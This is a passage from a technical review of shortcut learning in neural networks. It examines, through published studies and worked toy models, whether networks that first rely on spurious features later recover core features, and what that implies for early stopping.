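The margin reaches 2 at t = 8.3, 5 at t = 151 and 10 at about t = 21,800. The gradient points in the direction (1, 0.1) throughout, so the core feature still contributes 1% of the output.

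This is not clearly a failure, because any weights for which the two reliances add up to 1 fit the training distribution perfectly, and nothing in the data favours the core feature. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, which uses mostly the larger feature. The data could show that this choice was wrong only if the features sometimes disagreed.

### Joined images and gradient starvation

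The best-known experiment is by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or a truck, so that the digit and the vehicle each predicted the label perfectly. Standard image networks classified new images of this kind almost perfectly. Randomising the digits reduced accuracy to about chance, while randomising the vehicles barely changed it. The networks made almost no use of the vehicles, although they could have learned to classify them if the digits had not been there. Murali and colleagues' stacked images follow the same design.

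Pezeshki and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, offered an explanation based on the loss. They analysed wide networks trained with cross-entropy and showed how learning one feature strongly can slow the learning of others. In one example, the data formed two interlocking crescents with a small gap between them. A straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a roughly straight boundary instead of following the curves. Their remedy was to penalise large outputs, which limits the network's confidence so that well-fitted examples keep some of their gradient.

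A more recent attempt, Yunis's doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), changes the gradient. It studies the singular vectors of weight matrices, which are paired input and output directions. Each pair has a singular value that measures its strength. Large singular values grow faster during training, and their vectors settle into stable directions earlier, much as the fast direction does in the two-feature model. The thesis therefore uses projected gradient descent to make networks learn something else. This method trains in rounds and projects gradients off the top singular vectors. Linear probes recovered the CIFAR information substantially better from the middle layers of late-round models than from those of early-round models.

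This suggests that the network could represent the harder feature all along and lacked only a gradient towards it. However, the probes show only that the vehicle could be decoded, which doesn't establish that the network relied on it. In a separate test of linear probes on OOD data, Yunis found that ensembles built with this method did not seem to improve on ensembles of ordinary, independently trained networks.

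### The XOR proof, phase by phase

The experiments on joined images used perfect shortcuts. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study an imperfect one. Each input is a string of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values: it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third value is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ (corresponding to p_s), and the rest are noise.

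XOR is useful here because neither of the first two values predicts the label alone, so a linear model can use only the third. The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers together by SGD on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step. For each hidden unit, they track how strongly its input weights point in the spurious direction and in the direction that helps compute XOR, which they call the signal.

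During **Phase Ia**, each hidden unit's output weight a and spurious input weight w_sp come to have the same sign. Their signs are random at first. If they match, the unit already pushes the prediction in the direction of the spurious feature, and the gradient strengthens this effect. If they differ, the gradient moves w_sp through zero until they match. The phase is very short, taking roughly √(log d)/(η√d) iterations, where η is the learning rate, and it gets shorter as the dimension d grows.

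**Phase Ib** lasts about (log log d)/η iterations. With the signs aligned, w_sp grows exponentially, because each update is proportional to its current size plus a constant about the size of the initial weights. The signal also grows in proportion to its size, but its constant is smaller by a factor of about √d. Nothing suppresses the signal yet, but it starts far behind. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction on a typical example equals the spurious feature.

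**Phase II** takes up most of the training time, and in it saturation takes effect. Majority examples now have margins near some value γ, and minority examples have margins near −γ. The update to the spurious weight is approximately

η w_sp (1 − λ − ψ(γ)), where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)).

As γ grows, ψ(γ) approaches 1 and the spurious feature grows more slowly. The signal's growth slows even more, because its updates shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−γ). The signal therefore stays close to its initial size while the spurious feature continues to grow.

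The main result, Theorem 3.2, describes the network after about (log d)/η iterations, or slightly fewer if the initial weights are larger. With high probability, accuracy is then at least 1 − d^(−C) on majority examples and at most d^(−C) on minority examples, for some large constant C. As d grows, these accuracies approach 100% and 0%. Glasgow (2024) had shown that a network of this kind learns XOR in about this many iterations when there is no shortcut, so the shortcut prevents the network from learning XOR in the time that would otherwise be enough. Stopping earlier doesn't help, since the network already follows the shortcut by the end of Phase Ib.

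The proof assumes that the minority share λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so λ must shrink to zero as the dimension d grows. By the end of the period the theorem covers, γ has reached about log log d, and the factor e^(−γ) on majority examples has fallen to about 1/log d. Minority examples keep a factor near 1, but because λ is much smaller than 1/log d, their combined influence is still weaker than that of the saturated majority. The assumption therefore ensures that the period ends before the minority examples matter. The theorem does not cover what happens afterwards.

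### Early advantage in a convolutional network

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, had earlier studied a model closer to image recognition. Each input is a set of patches in any order. One patch contains the core feature with strength β_c, one contains the spurious feature with strength β_s, and the rest contain noise. The network applies each filter in its single layer to every patch and sums the cubes of the responses.

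Let x be a filter's response to one of the features. Early in training, gradient descent changes it approximately according to

x → x + ηAx²,

where A is close to β_c³ for the core feature. For the spurious feature it lies between (2α − 1)β_s³ and αβ_s³, where α is the share of majority examples. (These expressions omit logarithmic factors.) Growth proportional to x² is faster than exponential. In continuous time, x(t) = x(0)/(1 − ηAx(0)t), which becomes infinite at a finite time. Suppose that the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, that almost all examples are majority examples, and that both responses start at the same size. A is then nearly eight times as large for the spurious feature. When the spurious response takes off, the core response has grown by only a factor of about 1/(1 − 1/8), or 14%.

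Deng and colleagues prove a result of this form when β_c³ < (2α − 1)β_s³, where β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core and spurious features and α is the majority share of the data. Once the network has learned the spurious feature, its response to the core feature is still about as small as at random initialisation, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. At α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the condition holds whenever the core feature is less than about 97% as strong as the spurious one. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first, despite the imbalance.

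This proof also covers training only until the network has learned the spurious feature, which is when minority examples begin to provide most of the error. It therefore explains why the network relies more on the shortcut at first, but not whether that lasts. In an experiment on artificial data with 98% majority examples, ordinary training ended with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. But on Waterbirds it reached 70.0%, so the networks must have learned a good deal about the birds as well.

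### Changing the order of the data

If an early advantage has lasting effects, giving it to the core feature should help. Deng and colleagues do this with progressive data expansion. They first train on a small balanced subset, with every group cut to the size of the smallest, which in Waterbirds is 56 images. The spurious feature agrees with the label as often as it disagrees in this subset, so its gradients cancel at the start of training. They then add the remaining data a few examples at a time, 10 per step in their best Waterbirds runs, and keep the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

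| | Ordinary training | After balanced stage | After expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| CelebA | 45.0% | 87.8% | 91.0% |
| CivilComments | 58.2% | 67.7% | 71.5% |

Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy comes from the balanced stage. Adding the skewed data afterwards gives another three to four points, even though the same data would favour the shortcut in ordinary training. This is evidence that the order of the training data matters, which would be surprising if networks always learned the core feature soon after the shortcut.

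Deng and colleagues attribute the lasting benefit to momentum, which makes each update partly an average of past gradients. After the balanced stage, this average still points towards the core feature. Their experiments only partly support this explanation. On Waterbirds, resetting the optimiser after the balanced stage made accuracy fall quickly. On the artificial data, resetting momentum lowered worst-group accuracy only from 93.0% to 92.5% when they added new data gradually. Adding all the data at once reduced it to 74.2% even with momentum. Gradual addition may work mainly because it keeps the training set close to balanced for longer.

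The method requires group labels for the training data and selects its checkpoint using worst-group accuracy on validation data. Its results are therefore limited evidence about stopping times, and they don't show how long the core feature would keep its lead if training continued on the full dataset.

### Noise in the data and noise in the updates

The analyses so far predict that the model learns the shortcut first, whatever the source of randomness in training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that randomness can determine which feature dominates, and that its effect depends on its source.

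They treat each training example as a player with two strategies. The example's gradient can mainly strengthen either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is how much the example's loss falls after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population, and players occasionally switch at random. They ask which strategy the population settles on when these random switches become very rare.

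A core player does well when most others in the same update are core players, and badly when most are shortcut players. Full-batch gradient descent averages every update over the entire dataset, so if there are few core players, shortcut players always far outnumber them. Li and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the whole population then adopts the shortcut strategy. With small random batches, some core players happen to share a batch with many other core players and receive high payoffs. Under somewhat different assumptions, the whole population then adopts the core strategy.

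That result doesn't guarantee that the network will rely on the core feature. The network may have strengthened the shortcut too much to reverse, or it may reduce the remaining loss by memorising noise in individual examples. Li and colleagues represent memorisation by multiplying the learning speed of both parts of the network by e^(−τt), where a larger τ means noisier data. With the share of core players fixed, this is equivalent to running the noise-free equations and stopping them at time 1/τ, because the integral of e^(−τt) over all time is 1/τ. Noise therefore acts as a kind of forced early stopping, in which the useful gradient runs out while the shortcut is still ahead and further training cannot change the balance.

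When their simulations started with the shortcut well ahead, the core part of the network eventually overtook it at τ = 0.3 but not at τ = 0.8. Increasing the noise in the updates favoured the core feature.

Experiments on a version of Colored MNIST gave similar results. In this dataset, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and the digit always did. On clean images, the network learned colour first and later came to rely mainly on the digit. Adding random noise to the pixels increased the bias towards colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller batches reduced this bias.

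These experiments support a weaker claim than permanent blocking. In one comparison on slightly noisy images, full-batch training reached 97.10% accuracy on ID test data, and training with batches of 128 reached 98.06%. A network that used only colour would have scored about 90%. Even if all its errors were on minority examples, the full-batch network classified about 71% of those examples correctly, so it had learned to use the digit to a considerable extent. The game theory also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the network already has separate core and shortcut parts, and it postulates the rule by which strategies spread instead of deriving it from gradient descent.

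The distinction between the two kinds of noise may still matter for interpreting other results. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires very large batches, which keep the noise in each update small. If small batches do favour the core feature, the theorem describes conditions that are unusually good for the shortcut.

### A constant share of minority examples

The most direct way to test the blocking view is to hold the minority share constant. LaBonte and Muthukumar do this in simulations and a simplified calculation, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

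Their equation for Phase II shows what changes. The spurious weight stops growing when ψ(γ) = 1 − λ, which happens at a margin of

γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ).

If the margin passes this point, the minority examples outweigh the saturated majority and the spurious weight shrinks, so the shortcut cannot suppress the signal indefinitely. In simulations with 100 dimensions and 10 hidden units, several units learned the XOR signal at around step 500 when λ was large enough. The network eventually classified all majority and minority examples correctly. It kept the spurious feature, but in different hidden units from the signal, as Qiu and colleagues had also found.

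The simplified calculation follows a single hidden unit and gives the time at which the signal overtakes the shortcut. At γ*, the pulls of the majority and minority examples cancel on the spurious weight and add up to 2λ(1 − λ) on the signal, by the same calculation that gave the factor 4p_s(1 − p_s) earlier. The signal then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*,

and, if it starts at size s, it overtakes the shortcut after a time of log(√γ*/s)/R. Time is measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of iterations, starting when the shortcut has reached its equilibrium. For s = 0.001, the formula gives these values:

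| Minority share λ | Margin γ* | Growth rate R | Time until the signal overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.396 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 571 |

The time is finite for every positive λ, but it rises without limit as λ approaches zero. The exact values deserve little weight because the calculation neglects the signal's effect on the margins, which becomes important shortly before the crossing. The calculation also puts both features in one hidden unit, whereas in the simulations different units specialised in each feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a proof for the full network open.

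Even so, the catch-up view appears to be right on the main point, that the shortcut delays the core feature instead of blocking it, when the share of minority examples is constant and fresh data is unlimited. Saturation can even help at this stage, because it reduces the influence of the majority examples relative to the minority. In the two-feature model, blocking is permanent only when the shortcut is perfect.

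The blocking view still applies when the delay in learning core features is longer than any realistic training run, or when there are too few distinct minority examples. A network that sees the same 56 waterbirds on land in every epoch can memorise them, and their gradients then shrink towards zero too.

Neither the blocking view nor the catch-up view gives a reason to stop early, because on both views longer training may not improve performance under the shift but does not harm it.

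## The view that reliance on simple features grows late in training

According to the catch-up argument, a network that has learned one feature will next strengthen whatever reduces the remaining loss. This second feature need not be the core one. If the network first learns a core feature that misclassifies some training examples, it will later tend to strengthen a spurious feature that classifies them correctly. OOD accuracy may then peak before training converges and fall as the network fits the training data better, in which case stopping early would help.

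Reliance on shortcuts may also grow in a network that already classifies every training example correctly. The network can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, and relying more on a shortcut is sometimes the easiest way to do that.

### A small but perfect shortcut

The two-feature model shows the first route if the features in the catch-up case exchange roles. Let the core feature have amplitude a_c = 1 and agree with the label 90% of the time, and let the spurious feature have amplitude a_s = 0.1 and always agree with it. The solution is the same as before with the subscripts swapped:

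| t | r_c | r_s | Training accuracy | Accuracy, shortcut reversed | Accuracy, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 163 | 0.45 | 0.45 | jumps to 100% | falls to 0% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Until about t = 163, the model's predictions follow the core feature, and reversing the shortcut does not lower accuracy. After that, they follow the shortcut, and training accuracy rises from 90% to 100% while accuracy with the shortcut reversed falls from 90% to 0%.

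The kind of shift also matters, as the last column shows. If the test data contain no spurious feature (x_s = 0), the prediction is the sign of w_c x_c. The weight w_c shrinks towards zero but stays positive, so accuracy is 90% at every finite time. If the spurious feature becomes random instead, accuracy falls from 90% to 50% at the crossing.

This case and the catch-up case have identical loss and ID accuracy curves, with accuracy jumping from 90% to 100% at t = 163. The model becomes robust at that jump in the catch-up case but stops being robust at the same point here, so no stopping rule based only on those curves can be right in both cases.

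For a model to rely on the core feature first and the spurious feature later, the spurious feature must be harder to extract but predict the label more accurately. Waterbirds and the original Colored MNIST don't meet this condition, because their spurious features are easier to extract than the core features and models rely on them more from the start. A faint artefact that happens to match the labels perfectly would fit better.

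### Simple features gain importance in an image network

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that an ordinary image classifier can develop a preference for simple features late in training. The researchers trained a ResNet50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reaching a validation accuracy of 78.9%. They then decomposed the activations of its penultimate layer into 10,000 features, about five times the number of neurons in that layer. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the activations for any image are approximately a weighted sum of these directions. A feature's value z on an image is its weight in that sum.

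Their complexity measure asks how deep in the network a feature becomes easy to read. For each of n layers, they fitted a linear probe that predicts z from the layer's activations. If R²_ℓ is the share of the variance of z that the probe at layer ℓ predicts, the complexity is

K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_ℓ Var(z) R²_ℓ.

For a feature with variance 1 and ten layers, K is 0.1 if probes predict 90% of the variance at every layer, and 0.91 if they predict 90% at the last layer and none at the earlier ones. The simple features included grass, sky, lines, background blur and watermarks, and the complex ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs.

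Fel and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to a class's score. Since the final layer is linear, these contributions add up to the score, so importance is closer to reliance than to decodability. After epoch 1, important features were spread over all levels of complexity. By epoch 90, importance had clearly shifted toward simple features, and complex ones generally had low importance.

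This is compatible with the older finding that networks learn simple things first. Fel and colleagues also measured how early in training each of the final features became decodable, and complex features tended to become decodable later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. Simple features were therefore available early, but the network did not rely on them disproportionately until later.

Fel and colleagues also extracted a new set of 10,000 features at each epoch. The features' average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off, but complexity fell among the most important 1% as training went on. The researchers compare this to sedimentation, with the important features settling into the earlier layers.

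This does not show that reliance on shortcuts grows, because a feature that a network computes more simply need not be spurious. Simple features include the yellow of a lemon, which is arguably a core feature, as well as watermarks, which are usually spurious. The study sorted features by complexity and did not test the network on data with different correlations. In its one test of stability, which added random noise to the images, the simple features changed less than the complex ones, so relying on them might help under that kind of shift. The complex features also mattered collectively, since accuracy fell noticeably as Fel and colleagues removed them.

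The falling complexity of the top 1% of features has two possible explanations. The features in that group can differ from epoch to epoch, so the network may be replacing complex features with simple ones. It may instead be finding a shorter way to compute the same features. Fel and colleagues favour the second explanation. If they are right, a network could rely on the same properties of the image throughout training.

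Their complexity measure assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. They acknowledge that this is clearly false early in training, when the network represents some features in a needlessly complicated way. The measure overstates the complexity of those features, so the lack of a simplicity preference at epoch 1 could partly be an artefact of the measure.

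### A coloured pixel that takes over late

Observing the sequence in the two-feature model directly requires a known shortcut and a separate test set without it. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) uses both. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each training image has one coloured pixel in its upper-left corner that matches the label perfectly, and the clean test images are the same without the pixel.

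The main network has only two convolutional layers with three channels each, followed by a hidden layer of four units. It can reach at least 95% accuracy when trained on clean images. Monin trained many copies on the images with the pixel, starting from different random points. Each copy trained for up to 12,000 steps of 50 images, and Monin measured its accuracy with and without the pixel after every step.

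In many runs, accuracy with the pixel and accuracy without it (clean accuracy) rose together for a substantial period. The network was evidently using the digits, because it did about as well without the pixel. Then clean accuracy collapsed while accuracy with the pixel stayed high. Monin dates the start of this degradation to the first step at which the gap exceeds five percentage points and does so again in at least 81 of the next 90 steps.

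Monin's results show that a late collapse can happen, but not how common it is, because the study kept only runs that degraded after at least 500 steps. This selection suits the study's purpose, which was to predict degradation from what precedes it. The second architecture in the study, a small fully connected network, generally showed a lasting gap between the two accuracies and no late collapse.

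### Predicting the collapse

Monin's predictor uses nine quantities that can be measured without clean images: the training loss and accuracy, the sizes of the gradient and the parameter vector, two measures of how far the parameters have moved, the network's average confidence, its confidence on the examples it classifies correctly, and the entropy (uncertainty) of its predictions. For each quantity, the predictor uses the current value and the mean, standard deviation and slope over the last 100 steps. A logistic regression on these 36 numbers estimates whether degradation will begin within the next 200 steps.

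Half of the test cases came from the last 200 steps before degradation and half from earlier, so guessing would score 50%. Monin tested the predictor on held-out runs, on two independently generated sets of runs, and on the fully connected network without retraining:

| Predictor inputs | Held-out runs | Second set | Third set | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities, four summaries | 74% | 72% | 71% | 58% |
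| All nine, mean only | 71% | 70% | 70% | 61% |
| All nine, current value only | 63% | 61% | 63% | |
| Without training loss and accuracy | 71% | 69% | 67% | |
| Confidence and entropy only | 66% | 67% | 64% | 65% |
| Parameters and gradients only | 65% | 63% | 67% | 38% |
| Training time only | 50% | | | 50% |

Measurements from the recent past are more informative than current ones, and the number of steps taken does not help. Confidence and entropy were also informative on the other architecture, but parameter and gradient sizes did worse than guessing there, probably because their scales depend on the architecture.

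Some runs never degraded, so every warning on them was false. With all four summaries, the predictor wrongly flagged an average of 3% of the 100-step windows in these runs, compared with 9–13% using only the mean and 75–82% using only current values. Even 3% matters for a practical alarm, because a run of 12,000 steps has about 11,700 such windows and would produce about 350 false warnings. Neighbouring windows overlap heavily, though, so these might amount to only a few separate alarms.

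The two-feature model suggests a more basic limit on the predictor. In that model, swapping the core and spurious features doesn't change the distribution of the outputs, the length of the weight vector or the size of the gradients. All nine of Monin's quantities would therefore be the same in a run about to lose robustness as in a run about to gain it. The predictor works because every run it was trained on contained the same perfect shortcut. Monin claims only a proof of principle for this setting and says the results may not extend to other shifts or larger models.

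### Why removing the pixel does so much damage

Removing the shortcut caused the collapse in Monin's tiny convolutional network but left the linear model's accuracy at 90%. The collapse must therefore depend on something the linear model lacks, though the study does not establish what. The explanation that follows is conjecture.

One possibility is that a missing pixel favors one class. The linear model represents the spurious feature as +a_s or −a_s, so setting it to zero puts it halfway between the classes. A network with ReLU units may instead detect only one class's pixel. Suppose that this pixel adds 6 to the output, a constant term subtracts 3, and the digit adds or subtracts 1. Images with the detected pixel then score 2 or 4, while clean images and images with the other pixel score −2 or −4. The network would assign every clean image to the same class and be right about half the time,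 even though it used the digit as much as before.

The other possibility is that the network has too few units to represent both the digits and the pixel. Its last hidden layer has only four, so it might reuse a unit that had responded to digits for the pixel, and lose part of what it had learned. Applying a linear probe for the digit class before and after the collapse would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe were equally accurate both times, the first explanation would be more likely.

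A similar experiment provides some evidence that reliance on a shortcut can grow late in training without overtaking reliance on the core feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which compares optimisers, trained networks on images of digits with a pixel that also indicated the label, then tested them on images in which the digit and pixel disagreed. With SGD, accuracy on the digit declined somewhat and then stabilised, with no sign of collapse over 100 epochs. Both features remained present in the network throughout. Accuracy fell because the network's response to the pixel strengthened, not because its response to the digit weakened.

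### Confidence after the errors have gone

The mechanism described so far requires that the core feature alone misclassify some training examples. The second mechanism would operate even when the core feature is enough to classify every training example correctly. It depends on what still lowers the logistic loss once no errors remain.

This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights. Because of gradient saturation, the examples with the smallest margins soon dominate the gradient. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved that, for linear models on linearly separable data, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution. This solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of the weight vector. Equivalently, it is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

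A small example, constructed here, shows how this can favour a shortcut. Let the spurious feature have amplitude 0.3, and let the training set contain three kinds of example:

| | Share | Core feature × label | Spurious feature × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy majority | 90% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Hard majority | 5% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Minority, all easy | 5% | 1 | −0.3 |

The core feature has the right sign on every example, so it suffices on its own, but it would need a weight of 5 to give the hard examples a margin of 1. Using both features achieves this margin with a shorter weight vector. The maximum-margin solution is the shortest vector that satisfies 0.2w_c + 0.3w_s ≥ 1 for the hard examples and w_c − 0.3w_s ≥ 1 for the minority. This gives w_c = 1.67 and w_s = 2.22, with length 2.78. Reliance on the spurious feature, r_s = 0.3w_s, is then 0.67, which is 40% of the reliance on the core feature.

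At the start of training this ratio is much lower. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of its feature times the label, which is 0.96 for the core feature and 0.27 for the spurious one. The ratio is therefore 0.3 × 0.27 / 0.96, or about 8%. When it passes 20%, reversing the spurious feature flips the prediction on hard examples, and accuracy under reversal falls from 100% to 95%.

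The crossing happens very late, at several thousand units of time in a rough numerical solution. By then the model already assigns a probability of over 99.9% to the correct label of every easy example, and training accuracy has been 100% since the first step. The change would barely show on an ID validation set, because it affects only hard examples whose spurious feature disagrees with the label. These are about 1 in 400 examples if hard examples are equally common in both groups.

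The example assumes that the training set has no hard minority examples, which can easily happen by chance when the minority is small. A training set of 400 has 20 minority examples, and the probability that none of them is hard is 0.95^20, or 36%.

### Two kinds of skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) develop this idea into a general account in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They ask why linear classifiers use spurious features even in "easy-to-learn" tasks, where the core feature perfectly determines the label. Barsbey and colleagues note that other authors call these perception tasks.

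They attribute a fully converged classifier's reliance on the shortcut to geometric skew. On handwritten digits, the shortest weight vector that used only core features and gave every example a margin of 1 became longer as the dataset grew. They suspect this is because larger datasets contain more of the rare, hard examples. The minority is small, so fitting it alone takes a much shorter vector than fitting the whole dataset. A classifier can therefore keep its weight vector short by using the shortcut for the majority and adding just enough of the core feature to fit the minority, as in the example above.

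They also prove bounds on the result. Let ρ be the length of the core-only vector that fits the minority divided by the length of the one that fits all the data. If the spurious feature has amplitude 1, its weight in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√ρ ≤ w_s ≤ 1/ρ − 1.

For instance, if ρ is 1/25, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then reduces the output on a majority example by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1.

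Geometric skew does not arise in every dataset. When the core feature always equals the label and the spurious feature has amplitude 1, the data consist of only four distinct points, and the maximum-margin solution ignores the spurious feature however strongly it correlates with the label. But Nagarajan and colleagues found that gradient descent still used the spurious feature after long training. They call the cause statistical skew. In the first steps all examples have similar losses, so the majority outweighs the minority and gives the spurious feature a positive weight. Later gradients are too small to remove the feature's influence quickly.

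For the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss at large margins, solving the two training equations gives the ratio of the weights after the early steps as approximately

w_s / w_c ≈ ½ ln(p_s/(1 − p_s)) / ln(2√(p_s(1 − p_s)) t).

With p_s = 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.17 at t = 1,000 to 0.08 at t = 1,000,000, so training a thousand times longer only cuts the shortcut's relative influence by about half.

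Nagarajan and colleagues also isolated this effect in nonlinear networks. They started with equal numbers of majority and minority examples, then duplicated the majority examples until there were ten times as many. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, so any difference had to come from statistical skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature.

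The two skews have opposite implications for early stopping. Statistical skew does most harm early in training, and further training slowly reduces the harm. With geometric skew, the final solution still relies on the spurious feature. This reliance rises late in training only if it starts below its final level. It did so in the worked example because the spurious feature's amplitude was only 0.3. With an amplitude of 1, the ratio of spurious to core reliance would start at 94% and end at 40%, so longer training would help.

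### Fitting the exceptions with noise

A model can keep relying mainly on an available shortcut after very long training, even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a linear model and 1,000 training examples. Of the 300 inputs, one equals the label, one is a shortcut of amplitude 10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 are random noise. In the test set, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

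After 50,000 epochs, the model classified every training example correctly and its training loss was around 10^(−9), but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and on about 30% of the others.

In the two-feature model, the classifier eventually relies more on a perfect core feature than on the shortcut. Here it also has noise inputs, so it can use the shortcut for the majority and fit each minority example by its noise values. For example, it can multiply the noise vector of each of the roughly 100 minority examples by its label, add up the results, and use the sum as weights on the noise inputs. This raises each minority example's margin by about 298, the expected squared length of its noise vector. The margins of majority examples change by random amounts of typical size √(298 × 100), or about 173, which the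 shortcut can offset. (Both figures are before scaling the weights down.) Puli and colleagues prove that if the shortcut is large enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the minority makes up less than a tenth of the data, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

They argue that this explains why networks fail to adopt a more predictive feature later, while simplicity bias, the preference for simple features, explains only what networks learn first. In this task the two features are equally simple, since each is a single linear input.

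Their remedy is a loss that stops rewarding large margins. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas one that uses the shortcut gives larger margins to the majority. Puli and colleagues therefore tested four losses that increase again, or add a penalty, once outputs become large. One was the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed for gradient starvation. Worst-group accuracy, with checkpoints chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, improved on all three benchmarks:

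| | Ordinary training | Range over the four losses |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

These gains are evidence that large margins do some harm in real networks, but they don't show when the harm occurs. One result on CelebA is more relevant to timing. The best checkpoint from ordinary training came from epoch 13 of a run with a large learning rate and strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Its loss was still about 0.4 on both majority and minority examples, so its margins had not grown large. A run with a lower learning rate was about 20 points worse in worst-group accuracy and had higher losses on minority examples. Puli and colleagues suggest that large learning rates and weight decay make training too unstable to maximise the margin. If so, stopping before margins grow might have a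 similar benefit, but comparing runs with different settings cannot establish that.

In the linear experiment, the shortcut has amplitude 10, and the model relies on it more than on the core feature from the first step, so this is not a case of late growth. Here, the maximum-margin account explains why the core feature never recovers.

### In-context learning that disappears

How a network solves a task can also change late in training when there is no obvious shortcut. Some networks trained with weight decay generalise only briefly, and pretrained models can lose out-of-distribution accuracy during fine-tuning. One such change is well documented in transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

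In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to classify an image of a handwritten character that came after eight labelled images. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A network could succeed by copying the label of a matching image in the sequence, which is in-context learning, or by memorising every character's label in its weights.

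To tell the two apart, they gave characters new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each sequence, so that a network could predict them only through in-context learning. Accuracy on these sequences rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings had ended after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new experiments ran for up to 50 million steps. The decline was much the same in deeper networks and gentler in wider ones.

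Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the change inside a smaller transformer given sequences of two labelled images and a third to classify. In one test, which resembles the reversal of a shortcut, they swapped the labels of the two images so that in-context learning gave one answer and the memorised label gave the other. The network followed the swapped labels early in training but almost always followed the memorised ones by the end, although it could produce a memorised label only if that label appeared in the sequence.

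Both papers show that a model can switch from one adequate strategy to another with no sign of it in the training loss. The comparison with core and spurious features is weaker, because both strategies predict every training label correctly and which one works afterwards depends on the shift. In-context learning still works when the labels change, and memorisation still works when there is no matching image in the context.

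The maximum-margin account doesn't fit easily either. In the 2023 experiments, penalising large weights slowed or eliminated the loss of in-context learning. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than the strategy that replaces it. They suggest instead that the network changes strategy because a memorised label may allow greater confidence than attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to compare items in a sequence, which finds only an approximate match between two images of a character. This explanation is closer to the first route, in which a network moves to whatever predicts the label more exactly.

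The later experiments support that suggestion. In-context learning persisted when the image to be classified exactly matched one in the sequence. But the two strategies also shared much of the network's second layer, and in-context learning could emerge quickly only because the strategy that later displaced it was slowly developing at the same time. Neither feature helps the other in this way in the two-feature model, where each has its own weight and only slows the other's growth.

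## The view that training length is not what matters

There are two unrelated arguments that training length matters little. The first is that ordinary training gives the network a usable representation of the core feature, even when its output doesn't depend on that feature. The problem is therefore in the last layer's weights, which can be replaced with little compute. The second is that OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy so closely that stopping early cannot improve one at the expense of the other.

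### What remains decodable after training

The representation argument holds only if networks keep information they don't use. Hermann and Lampinen tested this on images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Linear probes on an untrained network's upper layers recovered all three features better than chance, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. Training the network to classify one feature made that feature easier to decode and the other two harder, though both could still be decoded better than chance.

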